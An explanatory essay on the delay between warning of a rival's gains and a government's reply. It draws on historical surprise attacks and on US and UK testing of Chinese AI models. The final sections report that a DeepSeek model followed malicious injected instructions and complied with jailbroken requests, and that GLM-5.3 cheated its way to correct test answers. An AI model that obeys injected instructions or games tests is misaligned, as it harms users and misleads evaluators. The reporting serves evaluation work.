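# The gap between warning of a rival's AI gains and a government's reply

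## The steps from detecting a rival's gain to replying to it

The warning-response gap is the delay between credible evidence of a rival's gain and an effective reply, or the failure to make such a reply. The term comes from conflict studies, where it means policymakers' tendency not to take early warnings seriously, let alone act on them (Ikani 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). That research deals mostly with violence and human rights abuses abroad, but the same gap can open when a competing state builds a better weapon or a stronger AI model. The narrower term "response lag" means the measured time between two dated events on the way to a reply, such as a model's release and a new rule.

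Much of the current interest in the subject concerns the rivalry between the United States and China. Frontier models are AI models among the most capable at a given date. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, anyone can download and run. These models trail the American leaders by some months. The leading laboratories also hold stronger models that they have not released, so a rival may have more capable models than the public can see.

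The United States tries to slow China with export controls, rules that require a government licence to sell certain technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls, and advanced AI chips are a main target. Two public bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), test models.

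### Seven steps

Between a rival's gain and a reply that works, a government has to get through roughly seven steps.

| Step | What enters | Who does the work | What leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Traces of the gain: a missile test, a patent, a model on a public website | Intelligence services, researchers, companies | A report that something has changed |
| Assessment | The report, and the technology itself if testers can get it | Analysts, laboratories, testing bodies such as CAISI | An estimate of the gain, with a degree of confidence |
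| Belief | The estimate | Heads of government, ministers, their close advisers | Acceptance that the gain is real and matters, or dismissal |
| Decision | The accepted warning and a set of options with costs | The same leaders | An order to reply, or a choice to leave things alone |
| Money or legal authority | The order | Legislatures, budget offices, agencies that write rules | Funds that officials may spend, or a rule in force |
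| Execution | The funds or the rule | Ministries, armed forces, contractors, licensing officers | Equipment, trained people, refused licences |
| Effect | The results of execution | Users at home, and the rival, who adjusts | A change in the relative position of the two sides |

This division into steps is somewhat arbitrary, and other people divide the process differently. The CIA has described a "fragile chain of warning" that runs from the emergence of a threat through collection, analysis and communication to the leaders' reaction. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024), a study of how American intelligence agencies understand warning, explains that a break at any link can lead to failure.

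Most of this literature covers only about the first half of the steps in the table. Ikani considers a warning fully successful once leaders receive it in time, accept it, understand it and see that they must consider a policy. American warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 meet that standard, although the invasion went ahead. The standard is fair for judging an intelligence service but too lenient for judging a whole government's reply, because the funding, legal work and building all come later.

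A two-way classification has a similar problem. The CIA's *Review Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (2025) describes Bronning and Stenslie's scheme, in which a Type A failure occurs when an intelligence service does not detect and communicate a threat, and a Type B failure occurs when policymakers do not act on the warning. Type B would include both a president who disbelieves a report and a legislature that takes a year to vote the money. Better evidence might help persuade the president but would do little to speed up the legislature.

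Belief and decision deserve separate rows for the same reason. Henry Kissinger reputedly told intelligence officers, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me", which is a complaint about belief. Davis (2003), a veteran CIA analyst, describes a failure of decision before the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to him, the public record showed that intelligence had given strategic warning of a major al-Qaeda attack, and that officials had received and believed it. The government still did not take measures to match, and Davis's explanation is that top officials were unwilling to accept the expense, public inconvenience and quarrels with special interests. He wrote for the CIA's own research centre, which had an interest in finding that the warning had worked, and he allowed for hindsight in officials' recollections. But the sequence he describes is possible in principle, and a chain that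 treated belief and decision as one step could not record it.

Responsibility also passes at this point from analysts, who identify and evaluate the options in Davis's division of labour, to policymakers, who recommend and choose. This handover is a weak point. *Capability Surprise* (2010), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the biggest problem was a failure to decide which possible surprises to act on, and how far. It attributed this partly to the lack of any systematic mechanism for choosing. *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, similarly argues that no single government office has the authority to turn warnings into preventive action.

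KCSI's *Born to Warn*, an essay on intelligence services and their duty to warn, accepts a conscious and informed choice not to mobilize as a proper response. This matters when counting failures, because a government that studies a rival's new model and concludes that it changes little has taken all the steps it needs to.

### Adding up the delay

If each step waits for the one before, the total lag is the sum of the seven. Often some of the work can overlap. Officials can seek money and write a rule at the same time, for example, and if execution needs both, only the slower of the two counts:

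Total lag = detection + assessment + belief + decision + (the longer of money and legal authority) + execution + effect

In an invented case, a rival releases a powerful open-weight model on day 0. Analysts notice it after 2 days and test it for 28. Leaders take another 45 days to accept the result and 15 to choose a reply, which brings the government to day 90. The reply is a domestic computing programme that needs new funds, which take 200 days, and a change in the law, which takes 80. Work on both starts at once, so building begins on day 290, when the funds arrive. Building takes 120 days, and the new machines need 50 more to make a difference, so the reply takes effect on day 460.

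If the testers work twice as fast, the government saves 14 days out of 460, about 3 per cent. If the lawyers finish in 20 days rather than 80, it saves nothing, because the builders are still waiting for the money. If a standing reserve supplies the funds in 30 days and the lawyers still take 80, the total falls by 120 days to 340. The money arrives 170 days sooner, but the builders now have to wait for the lawyers. Speeding up the slowest branch shortens the total only until another branch becomes the slowest.

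Fixed dates have the same effect even without parallel work. If the budget office in the example accepts new requests only on day 100, leaders who are ready on day 90 wait ten days, and the reply works on day 470. With faster testing they would be ready on day 76, but they would wait 24 days and the reply would still work on day 470. Governments have long known this. Davis writes that during the Cold War, American analysts timed their estimates of future Soviet nuclear weapons to the Pentagon's yearly procurement schedule and the congressional budget calendar.

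More of the steps can overlap than the formula allows. Lawyers can draft a rule while testing continues. Proctor observes that when a national leader receives a warning, lower-level commanders can begin preparing or training before any order arrives. Companies can also act without waiting for the government. But some steps must happen in order. An agency cannot lawfully spend money it has not been granted, and a factory has no effect until it produces something.

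Rushing one step can also lengthen another. Ikani points out that a quicker warning leaves analysts less time to assess the threat, which reduces accuracy somewhat. In the invented case, the reply would come later if a 14-day test left leaders unconvinced and they took 65 days to believe the result instead of 45. Adding up typical durations does not account for this dependence between the lags.

The total in the example is counted from the gain itself, but the warning-response gap begins only when there is credible evidence of the gain. In the example, that was day 2, when anyone could download the model and try it. For a secret programme, the two dates might be years apart.

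### Strategic warning, tactical warning and gains without a date

Strategic warning is notice that a serious threat is developing, without its exact time, place or form. Tactical warning is notice that a specific hostile act is imminent. In a 2017 Pentagon handbook that Proctor reproduces, strategic warning comes months to years before the event, operational warning days to weeks before, and tactical warning typically hours before or less. Not everyone uses the same limits, and Proctor would drop the terms because fixed periods let agencies disclaim responsibility for threats that fall outside them, and because different threats need different lead times.

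The distinction is still useful for these steps because it determines which ones a government can finish in time. A few hours may be enough to put existing forces on alert, but not to approve funding or build anything. Tactical warning therefore helps mainly those governments that completed the slow steps earlier, on strategic warning. Davis cites an argument among intelligence scholars that a prepared government without warning of a specific attack limits damage better than an unprepared one with it. Wirtz, in *The Key to Intelligence Success*, goes further and says that strategies requiring weeks or months of warning are doomed to fail. He is writing about intelligence and dramatic events such as the 2001 attacks, but replies to a rival's technology often need even more time. Proctor notes that warnings about emerging technologies may call for decisions on research, investment and budgets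 years in advance.

The early steps are easier to describe for a military attack, because somebody intends it and it begins at a definite moment, after which there is no doubt that it is happening. After Pearl Harbor, the belief step took almost no time. Many technological gains have no such moment, though some do, such as the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, which came at least five years earlier than intelligence estimates had anticipated. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) defines its subject as a technological development that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and requires a major response. The surprise can come from the invention, its timing, a new use or the speed of its adoption.

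DeepSeek-R1, a model that a Chinese company released in January 2025, shows how hard it can be to say when a response lag begins. The release shocked American policymakers, who had assumed that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that most AI researchers were not shocked, because publications, patents and commercial activity had shown China's progress as it happened. The policymakers lacked regular contact with the people who followed that work. The lag could be measured from the release or from the earlier papers, and the choice could change the result a good deal, so any figure for a government's speed has to come with its starting event.

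People also disagree about what a technological gain means, long after they agree that it has happened. Early reports of a breakthrough can be hard to tell from error or hype. A capable model may be a commercial product, a military tool or both. Langan Riekhof and Lin concede that calling a surprise strategic is partly a matter of discretion, since it depends in part on how policymakers react. This uncertainty can lead to a false alarm, a warning of a threat that does not exist or is much smaller than reported. It can also let a government delay indefinitely, because no attack forces it to decide.

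### Balancing, and why a late reply may fail

Scholars of international politics call it balancing when a state builds up its own strength or joins allies to offset a rival's growing power. Export controls can serve the same end by holding the rival back. Underbalancing means doing too little or nothing against a real and visible threat.

Balancing has a moving target. Say the rival leads by an amount G when it is first noticed, and the lead grows by g each month until the reply takes effect. From then on the lead shrinks by c each month. After a lag of L months the lead stands at G + gL, and the two sides draw level after

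L + (G + gL)/c months.

Every extra month of lag therefore postpones parity by 1 + g/c months. With a starting lead of 6 units and g and c both at 1, parity comes in month 16 after a lag of 5 months and in month 36 after a lag of 15, so ten more months of lag delay parity by twenty months. If the reply slows the growth of the lead without reversing it, parity never comes. The steady rates are a simplification, and a poor one if a lead in AI helps its holder advance faster.

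A late reply can also address the product that testers examined after the rival has moved on to its successor. Some gains can't be reversed by then, since no government can collect every copy of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Ikani, drawing on Wirtz's work on the Tet Offensive in Vietnam, describes a critical point after which a warning brings diminishing returns, because defenders need time to mobilize. When the last messages about a Japanese attack reached Pearl Harbor on the morning of 7 December 1941, it may already have been too late for effective military action.

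Governments can also misjudge how much time they have. The Defense Science Board found that the United States sometimes knew about a rival's development but was still surprised by how quickly the rival fielded it, often because Americans assumed the rival's procedures were as slow as their own.

A late reply can still be useful. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. The United States could no longer be first, but its reply included founding a research agency, ARPA, in 1958. The agency, now called DARPA, still funds military technology.

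## Whether surprise comes from missing information or slow response

Better intelligence should shorten the delay if governments reply late because they learn too little, but not by much if they usually know enough and still don't act, since most of the delay then comes in the later steps. Scholars have argued about this since the 1960s, mostly over surprise military attacks, which have definite dates and archives that open after some decades.

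The American political scientist Richard Betts takes the second view in *Surprise Attack* (1982). He examined attacks from the mid-twentieth century and concluded that they succeed because political leaders disbelieve warnings, not because intelligence services fail to give any. O'Rourke's 1983 review, *Strategic Military Surprise/Surprise Attack*, quotes a fuller version of the thesis, in which leaders either refuse to believe the intelligence or react to it too slowly. Leaders who believe a warning can therefore still respond too late. O'Rourke cites a NATO study from the late 1970s, which found that the alliance would need most of a week to reach complete readiness after its governments authorized mobilization.

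Surprise is also a matter of degree, since a defender can be wrong about whether an attack will come, or only about when, where or how. *Surprise Attack*, a Chilean review of Betts's book by Meneses Ciuffardi, gives three examples of countries that had only part of the information. France in 1940 did not know how Germany would attack, the Soviet Union in 1941 did not know when, and the United States later that year did not know where Japan would strike.

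### What the Soviet Union and Israel knew

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Winston Churchill had warned Stalin in April, and Soviet agents abroad had reported German preparations during the spring. On 14 June the Soviet news agency TASS publicly dismissed rumours of an attack. Betts explains that Stalin hoped to avert an invasion by avoiding defensive measures that Germany might find provocative. The order to alert the border forces went out only in the first hours of 22 June, too late for many units. This case fits the thesis well because Stalin had the warnings and the power to order preparations, but chose not to. Still, some of the warnings had named dates that passed without an attack, so his information on timing was poor.

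Israel's experience in 1973 is harder to classify. Israeli plans assumed 48 hours of clear notice, enough to call up the reserves and move them to the border. The sequence below follows Copple's *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (2024), except for the May entry, which comes from the notes to Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978).

| Date | What Israel could see | What followed in Israel |
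|---|---|---|
| From late 1972 | Egypt seeks more Soviet fighters, anti-aircraft missiles and anti-tank missiles | Intelligence expects no war before winter 1973 |
| May 1973 | The Israeli command rates an attack more likely than it will in October | No attack comes, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, loses credibility |
| About a week before the war | Egypt calls up four divisions of reservists for its yearly exercise | Analysts see another exercise |
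| 4 October | Egypt releases 20,000 reservists | Analysts find this reassuring |
| 5 October | More infantry and munitions move towards the Suez Canal | Senior commanders realize that this is no exercise |
| 6 October | Egypt attacks | A partial call-up begins that morning, at least two days later than planned |

Israeli intelligence assumed, in what it called "the Concept", that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to prevent Israeli counterattacks deep inside Egypt. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, therefore watched Egypt's airfields. But Egypt had decided to open the war with a ground crossing of the canal, and its yearly exercises had accustomed Israeli analysts to seeing troops there.

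Some people did read the evidence correctly. O'Rourke mentions an Israeli intelligence officer who predicted the attack several days ahead, and a briefer at the US National Security Agency (NSA) who argued two days beforehand that war was imminent. But much of the disbelief was inside the intelligence service. In *Sudden Attack*, the subject of Siman-Tov (2020), the Israeli scholar Uri Bar-Joseph holds the heads of intelligence personally responsible for the collapse of warning. This counts against blaming political leaders, who were listening to their own experts. Still, the politicians share some of the blame. Ikani notes that they did receive warning and were reluctant to mobilize, partly because of the damage to the economy.

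In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Betts argued that analysis and decision influence each other instead of happening in sequence, so an intelligence failure can't be separated from a policy failure. If he is right, nobody can divide the blame for 1973 neatly between Zeira's office and the cabinet.

### Noise, and messages that nobody had translated

In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, gave the classic account of how a government can hold the evidence of an attack and still not see it coming. In December 1941, American officials could read top-secret Japanese codes and usually predicted Japan's diplomatic moves. According to Wohlstetter, however, the relevant evidence was scattered among several agencies. Some of it was lost in the "noise" of other signals, which pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Bureaucracy slowed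 some of it, and secrecy kept some from the people who needed it. She objects to blaming the leaders because the warnings stand out only to people who already know which ones mattered.

On 27 November 1941, ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US navy warned its commanders of possible Japanese aggression, and its analysts in Hawaii expected Japan to attack British Malaya. According to Copple, the army's intelligence staff in Hawaii did not receive that warning or learn that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes. The Japanese fleet kept radio silence while stations on land sent false traffic, and a US navy intelligence officer assumed that the silent carriers were in home waters. At 7:02 on the morning of the attack, radar operators on Oahu detected approaching aircraft. The duty officer took them for American bombers and told the operators to disregard them.

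Americans had imagined an attack on Pearl Harbor, but they did not expect one on the morning it came. Their war games had begun with one, and in December 1940 the commandant of the naval forces in Hawaii had written that Japan's first attack would probably be an air strike there.

Wohlstetter wrote that the failure at Pearl Harbor "was not for want of the relevant materials", in a passage reprinted in The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*. But Parker, in a later volume of the United States Cryptologic History, studied Japanese navy messages that were not translated until 1945. They revealed plans for war and exercises by a large carrier force, with an objective somewhere in the Pacific far from Indochina and the Philippines. The messages would have contradicted the expectation of an attack to the south, but no leader had the chance to believe or disbelieve them at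 the time. The case that missing information caused the surprise at Pearl Harbor is therefore stronger than either Betts or Wohlstetter suggests.

### Precise warning and receptive leaders

Erik Dahl, a retired navy intelligence officer, agrees with Betts that leaders have to be receptive but puts more weight on the intelligence they receive. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, a review of Dahl's 2013 book, reports his finding that defenders prevent attacks when precise tactical warning reaches leaders who are willing to use it. Broad strategic warning rarely has this effect. His best evidence is a comparison between Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway six months later. Before Midway, American intelligence supplied specific information on Japanese plans, and commanders who remembered Pearl Harbor accepted it. Both the intelligence and the commanders' receptiveness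 had changed, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

Dahl found the same pattern in terrorism. Before the 1998 bombings of American embassies in East Africa, officials knew the attackers were hostile but lacked a warning specific enough to persuade anyone to act. In 1993 they had specific intelligence about a plot against New York, and they took it seriously because of the World Trade Center bombing earlier that year. The reviewer finds these cases convincing but is less impressed by a chapter that goes through nine more attacks from an American viewpoint. That chapter leaves unclear what Washington could have done about the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia or Afghanistan, even if its leaders had taken the warnings seriously.

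More recent cases mostly support Dahl. Proctor (2025), in *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, reviewed 16 case studies and found none that contradicted him. Strategic warning did help in one of them, in which a firm with Russian connections tried to acquire critical technology by buying a Norwegian company, Bergen. Earlier warnings about such purchases had led the government to create legal powers, which officials used when a specific warning arrived.

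The Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 shows that detailed intelligence does not always convince people. Wirtz (2024), in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, cites reports that Israeli intelligence had a copy of the plan at least a year earlier. In July 2023 an analyst reported that Hamas was training for at least part of it. Officers did not dispute such reports but thought the plan was beyond Hamas's abilities. Days before the attack, Israeli intelligence estimated that Hamas could break through the border barrier in a few places at most, but it broke through in about 30. The intelligence was precise about the method but did not include a date, so the case does not refute Dahl outright. It is also not a clear case of political disbelief, because it is still uncertain whether civilian leaders saw the plan.

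Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett come closer to Betts's view. In Copple's summary, they argue that American intelligence gave "unambiguous warning" of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and that presidents and defence leaders largely failed to recognize it because they were pursuing other policies. Copple doubts that the term is usable. At one planning meeting, American officers argued for more than 90 minutes about what would count as unambiguous warning and ended up disagreeing more than when they started. If professionals cannot agree in advance on what counts, it is risky to conclude decades later that a president had unambiguous warning.

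Korea illustrates the difficulty. According to O'Rourke, General MacArthur's Far East command warned Washington of a North Korean attack more than 1,200 times between June 1949 and June 1950, or over three times a day. Warnings this frequent gave Washington little idea of which day to prepare for.

### One warning, several governments

Several governments heard much the same warning before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, which makes it easier to tell whether they lacked information or did not believe it. American and British intelligence alerted their own governments about three months ahead, and Washington published much of its intelligence. The Biden administration accepted the warning, but Paris and Berlin did not, and the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was still in Kyiv when the invasion began. Ikani attributes the disbelief largely to earlier American failures,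 notably over Iraq. The allies may not have seen everything Washington had, so missing details could explain part of the difference, but they had heard the central claim many times.

Believing the warning did not make governments reply early either. The Cipher Brief's article points out that they prepared sanctions in advance but imposed the most important ones only after Russian forces had crossed the border. Arms deliveries to Ukraine also grew substantially only then. The article treats both delays as failures to use the warning to prevent the invasion. That criticism is fair for the arms deliveries, since Ukrainian forces could have used the extra time to train, but less fair for sanctions, because the threat of sanctions can deter an attack only before governments impose them.

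People who ask only whether a warning succeeded will struggle with a case like this one. Ikani's 2025 typology replaces the yes-or-no answer with separate grades for analysis, for the process of getting the warning to the right people, and for its political reception. Each grade runs from full success through near success, moderate success or failure, and significant failure to complete failure. Ikani applies it to three cases:

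| Case | Analysis | Process | Political reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in Britain | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success or failure |
| The EU before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 | Moderate success or failure | Near success | Significant failure |

Crimea is close to Betts's pattern, because warnings reached the EU's foreign ministers but were met with disbelief. In the American case, most of the time was lost to passing along a correct warning, rather than to missing information or disbelief at the top. Dutch intelligence penetrated a Russian hacking group in 2014 and told the NSA in 2015 about an intrusion into the Democratic National Committee. The FBI received the warning that summer. In September an agent called the committee's switchboard, which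 transferred him to a general help desk. The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016, and WikiLeaks published 20,000 emails the next month.

These grades are one scholar's judgements. Ikani chose the cases to illustrate the typology, not to test it, so the grades cannot show which kind of failure is most common. However, they show that a government can do well on one dimension and badly on another, which is a problem for any theory that names a single main cause.

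### Hindsight and attacks that never happened

All of these accounts draw on records that people sorted after the event, so it helps to check what informed observers thought beforehand. On the eve of Russia's intervention in Crimea, a poll of 905 international relations scholars found that only 14 per cent considered an annexation likely. Anyone who now finds the warnings obvious has to explain why so few specialists expected annexation.

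Hindsight is more misleading when attacks are rare, because even a good warning service can then raise mostly false alarms. A service might raise the alarm in 90 per cent of the weeks that precede an attack and in 5 per cent of all other weeks. If one attack comes in ten years, or 520 weeks, leaders will hear about 26 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones, so any single alarm has about a 3 per cent chance of being right. A historian who reads only the file for the week of the attack will miss the false alarms and conclude that the service was excellent and the leader would not listen.

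If more precise reporting cut false alarms to 0.1 per cent of weeks, the chance that an alarm was right would rise to about 63 per cent. This may partly explain why leaders responded to specific intelligence in Dahl's cases. But a 3 per cent chance of invasion can still justify minor precautions, so the low probability is no excuse for refusing even those, as Stalin did.

The choice of cases causes a separate problem. Ben-Zvi (1995), in *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War*, notes that many scholars concentrated on a few famous events such as Pearl Harbor, the German invasion of 1941 and the Korean War. Thwarted attacks are far more numerous and attract less attention, according to the War Room podcast's introduction to an interview with Betts. Researchers who study only successful surprises will find ignored warnings every time, but they can't tell how often leaders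 heeded similar ones.

Even a careful researcher will miss some successful warnings, because a prediction of attack looks false when the defender mobilizes and the attacker calls off the operation. No attack followed Israel's alarm of May 1973, but that alone does not show whether Egypt had meant to attack then.

Dahl's comparison of failures with successes avoids part of this problem, since he can see what differed between them. But it probably still understates the value of strategic warning. Tactical successes leave evidence that researchers can count, such as an arrested conspirator or a sunken carrier. If a broad warning leads a country to strengthen its defences for years, an enemy may never plan the attack, so there is no plot to count.

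These corrections weaken Betts's thesis but do not refute it. The victims of the best-documented attacks nearly always had some warning, and several had enough to justify precautions they did not take. It is less certain that political leaders' disbelief is the main cause of surprise, because intelligence chiefs, military commanders and poor communication account for many of the recorded failures. Dahl's claim that specific warning helps is plausible for attacks, but his evidence cannot establish that strategic warning seldom helps.

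### Technological gains

A warning of attack has to estimate what an enemy intends to do, and the enemy can change its mind. If a correct warning leads the enemy to cancel, there is no attack to show that the warning was right. A released AI model has its capabilities whether or not anyone predicted them, so testers can check afterwards who was right. They can't check warnings about secret projects this way, or estimates of future growth, which can be badly wrong, as British fears of German battleship building were in 1909.

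Dahl's prescription is harder to apply to AI. A rival's AI gains have no hour of attack, so the precise tactical warning that prompted leaders to act in his cases may never arrive. Governments would then have to act on strategic warning, which he finds they are worst at doing. The Bergen case is more encouraging because it concerned technology and the government already had legal powers in place when the specific threat appeared.

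Slow belief does seem to carry over to cases where no enemy is hiding anything. An article in War on the Rocks describes the American submarine torpedoes of the Second World War, which ran too deep and failed to detonate. Senior officers blamed poor training and shooting, and the engineers denied that their design could be at fault. The submarine force took years to acknowledge and fix the defects, even though its crews were reporting the failures. This is only indirect evidence, because the problem was a fault in American equipment and not a rival's gain. But it shows how long an institution can resist test results it dislikes.

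The American surprise at DeepSeek-R1 seems similar to Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor, because the knowledge existed but had not reached policymakers. Collecting more intelligence would have added little to what AI researchers already knew.

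## How governments test a rival's AI models and report the results

When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, American officials can download the model and test what it can do. CAISI does most of this testing. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. CAISI must also assess the adoption of foreign AI, the state of international competition, and possible security flaws or malign influence in adversaries' systems.

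Daniel Remler, who used to lead AI diplomacy at the State Department, argues in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI is underfunded even for its current duties. He estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust operation, including regular tests of Chinese models.

UK AISI has operated since 2023, and Remler writes that it is widely considered the most capable government body of its kind. But until 2026, its published evaluations covered only American systems.

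Policymakers also hear from other bodies. For an inquiry into Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China received classified briefings and used a September 2026 advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. Estonia's foreign intelligence service examined DeepSeek-R1 and found that it distorted facts about the Baltic states. Japan's AI Safety Institute published a test of a later Chinese model, GLM-5.3, on 30 October 2026. 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's. Intelligence agencies can also look for things that testing a model will not reveal, such as which chips the developer used, its ties to the army, and what it has not yet released.

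### Turning test results into a lag

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the procedure most clearly. Z.ai is a Beijing company formerly known as Zhipu. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. It did not use Z.ai's online service, which might have given different results. To check that it had set the model up correctly, CAISI reproduced the scores Z.ai had published for two tests.

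The evaluators measured the model's abilities on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Two covered cyber skills, two software engineering, two science and three mathematics. Most of these are public, but CAISI keeps PortBench private so that developers can't train on it. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. Other tests covered the model's safeguards and its resistance to hijacking by instructions hidden in emails or documents.

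To combine the scores, CAISI treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions, a method that comes from psychological testing. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task.

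DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, scored 800 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high. If V4 has an even chance of solving it, GPT-5.5 has about a 93 per cent chance.

CAISI also plots the scores against release dates and fits a straight line through each country's record-setting models, to estimate how long ago the best American models performed as well as the best Chinese models do now. By this measure, CAISI estimated that V4 was about eight months behind. Its nearest American equivalent, GPT-5, was then about eight months old.

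On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which implied a lag of only about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement with CAISI's estimate. V4 scored 97 per cent on one mathematics benchmark, against 100 for GPT-5.5, but only 44 per cent on PortBench, against 78. A test on which every strong model scores above 90 cannot separate them well, and a developer may have trained its model on public questions, even by accident. CAISI's estimate is probably better, because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and some of them were not public. But the estimate gives five subject areas equal weight, and a different weighting could change the estimated lag.

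The lag also varies by subject. When GLM-5.2 came out, it matched an American model about six months old in overall ability, but one only about four months old in cyber ability.

### From release to publication

| Model | Release | Testing | Publication | Release to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | Within a week, according to Remler | 30 September 2025 | 253 days |
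| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | By April 2026 | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | No exact figure |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Complete on 8 July 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | Within the week after release | 23 July 2026 | 7 days |

R1 is the outlier, at 253 days. Remler says he saw CAISI test it within a week, but the results were then held up for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive. If he is right, the testers had an answer for nearly all of that time. His account is one former official's recollection, in an article that argues for faster testing. Part of the delay may also have an innocent explanation, since R1 came out on the day Donald Trump took office, and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, did not start until the following month.

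The report of 30 September contained much more than a test from January could have. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, including GPT-5, which had only come out that August. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on American models. When testers used a common trick for evading safeguards, that DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* described the report as the first comprehensive assessment of DeepSeek by a government agency.

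For eight months, policymakers had no CAISI report to work from. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China judged that the American lead in AI was closer to three months than to the often-cited 18, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. An early CAISI report might not have settled how large the lead was, but it would have given both sides some public measurements to argue from.

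Later reports appeared much sooner. CAISI found in December 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. It still trailed older American models on cyber and software tasks that require a model to work as an agent. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI did not publish the report until nine days after testing ended, and by then Moonshot had announced a stronger model.

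That model was Kimi K3, which CAISI and UK AISI assessed together. It was the first Chinese model to receive a standalone assessment from UK AISI. One of their two main tests, ExploitBench, asks a model to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious result, whereas the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

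The other test used a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The UK AISI / CAISI assessment concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. It also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying.

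The testers finished in a week partly because they ran fewer tests. Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights, and the testers ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. They estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate had a wider margin of error than those for other models. The full evaluation of GLM-5.2 took 22 days.

### What the tests can miss

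CAISI and UK AISI can test a foreign model only if they have access to it, which in practice has meant waiting for its release. Laboratories hold some models back, so the lag between public models may differ from the lag between the best existing models.

Small changes in method also affect the results. GLM-5.2's scores on the mathematics benchmarks were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. Its ExploitBench score was 21.4 per cent in the report of 17 July and 24 per cent in the one published six days later. The stated margin of error was 0.9 points, so something in the set-up probably changed. This is a reason to ignore differences of two or three points, but not to doubt the finding that K3 was ahead of GLM-5.2.

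A model can also get correct answers on a test by cheating, and an evaluator who doesn't notice will overestimate its skill. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the company Irregular in which Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did so. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 carried out multi-stage attacks, so cheating cannot explain all of its apparent ability.

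Tests can also underestimate a model, because testers limit the computing effort it may use on a task and a determined attacker could use more. They can overestimate a model too, because the simulated network is easier to attack than a real company's network. It has no active defenders, does not penalize a model for setting off alarms, and contains a deliberate route to the goal.

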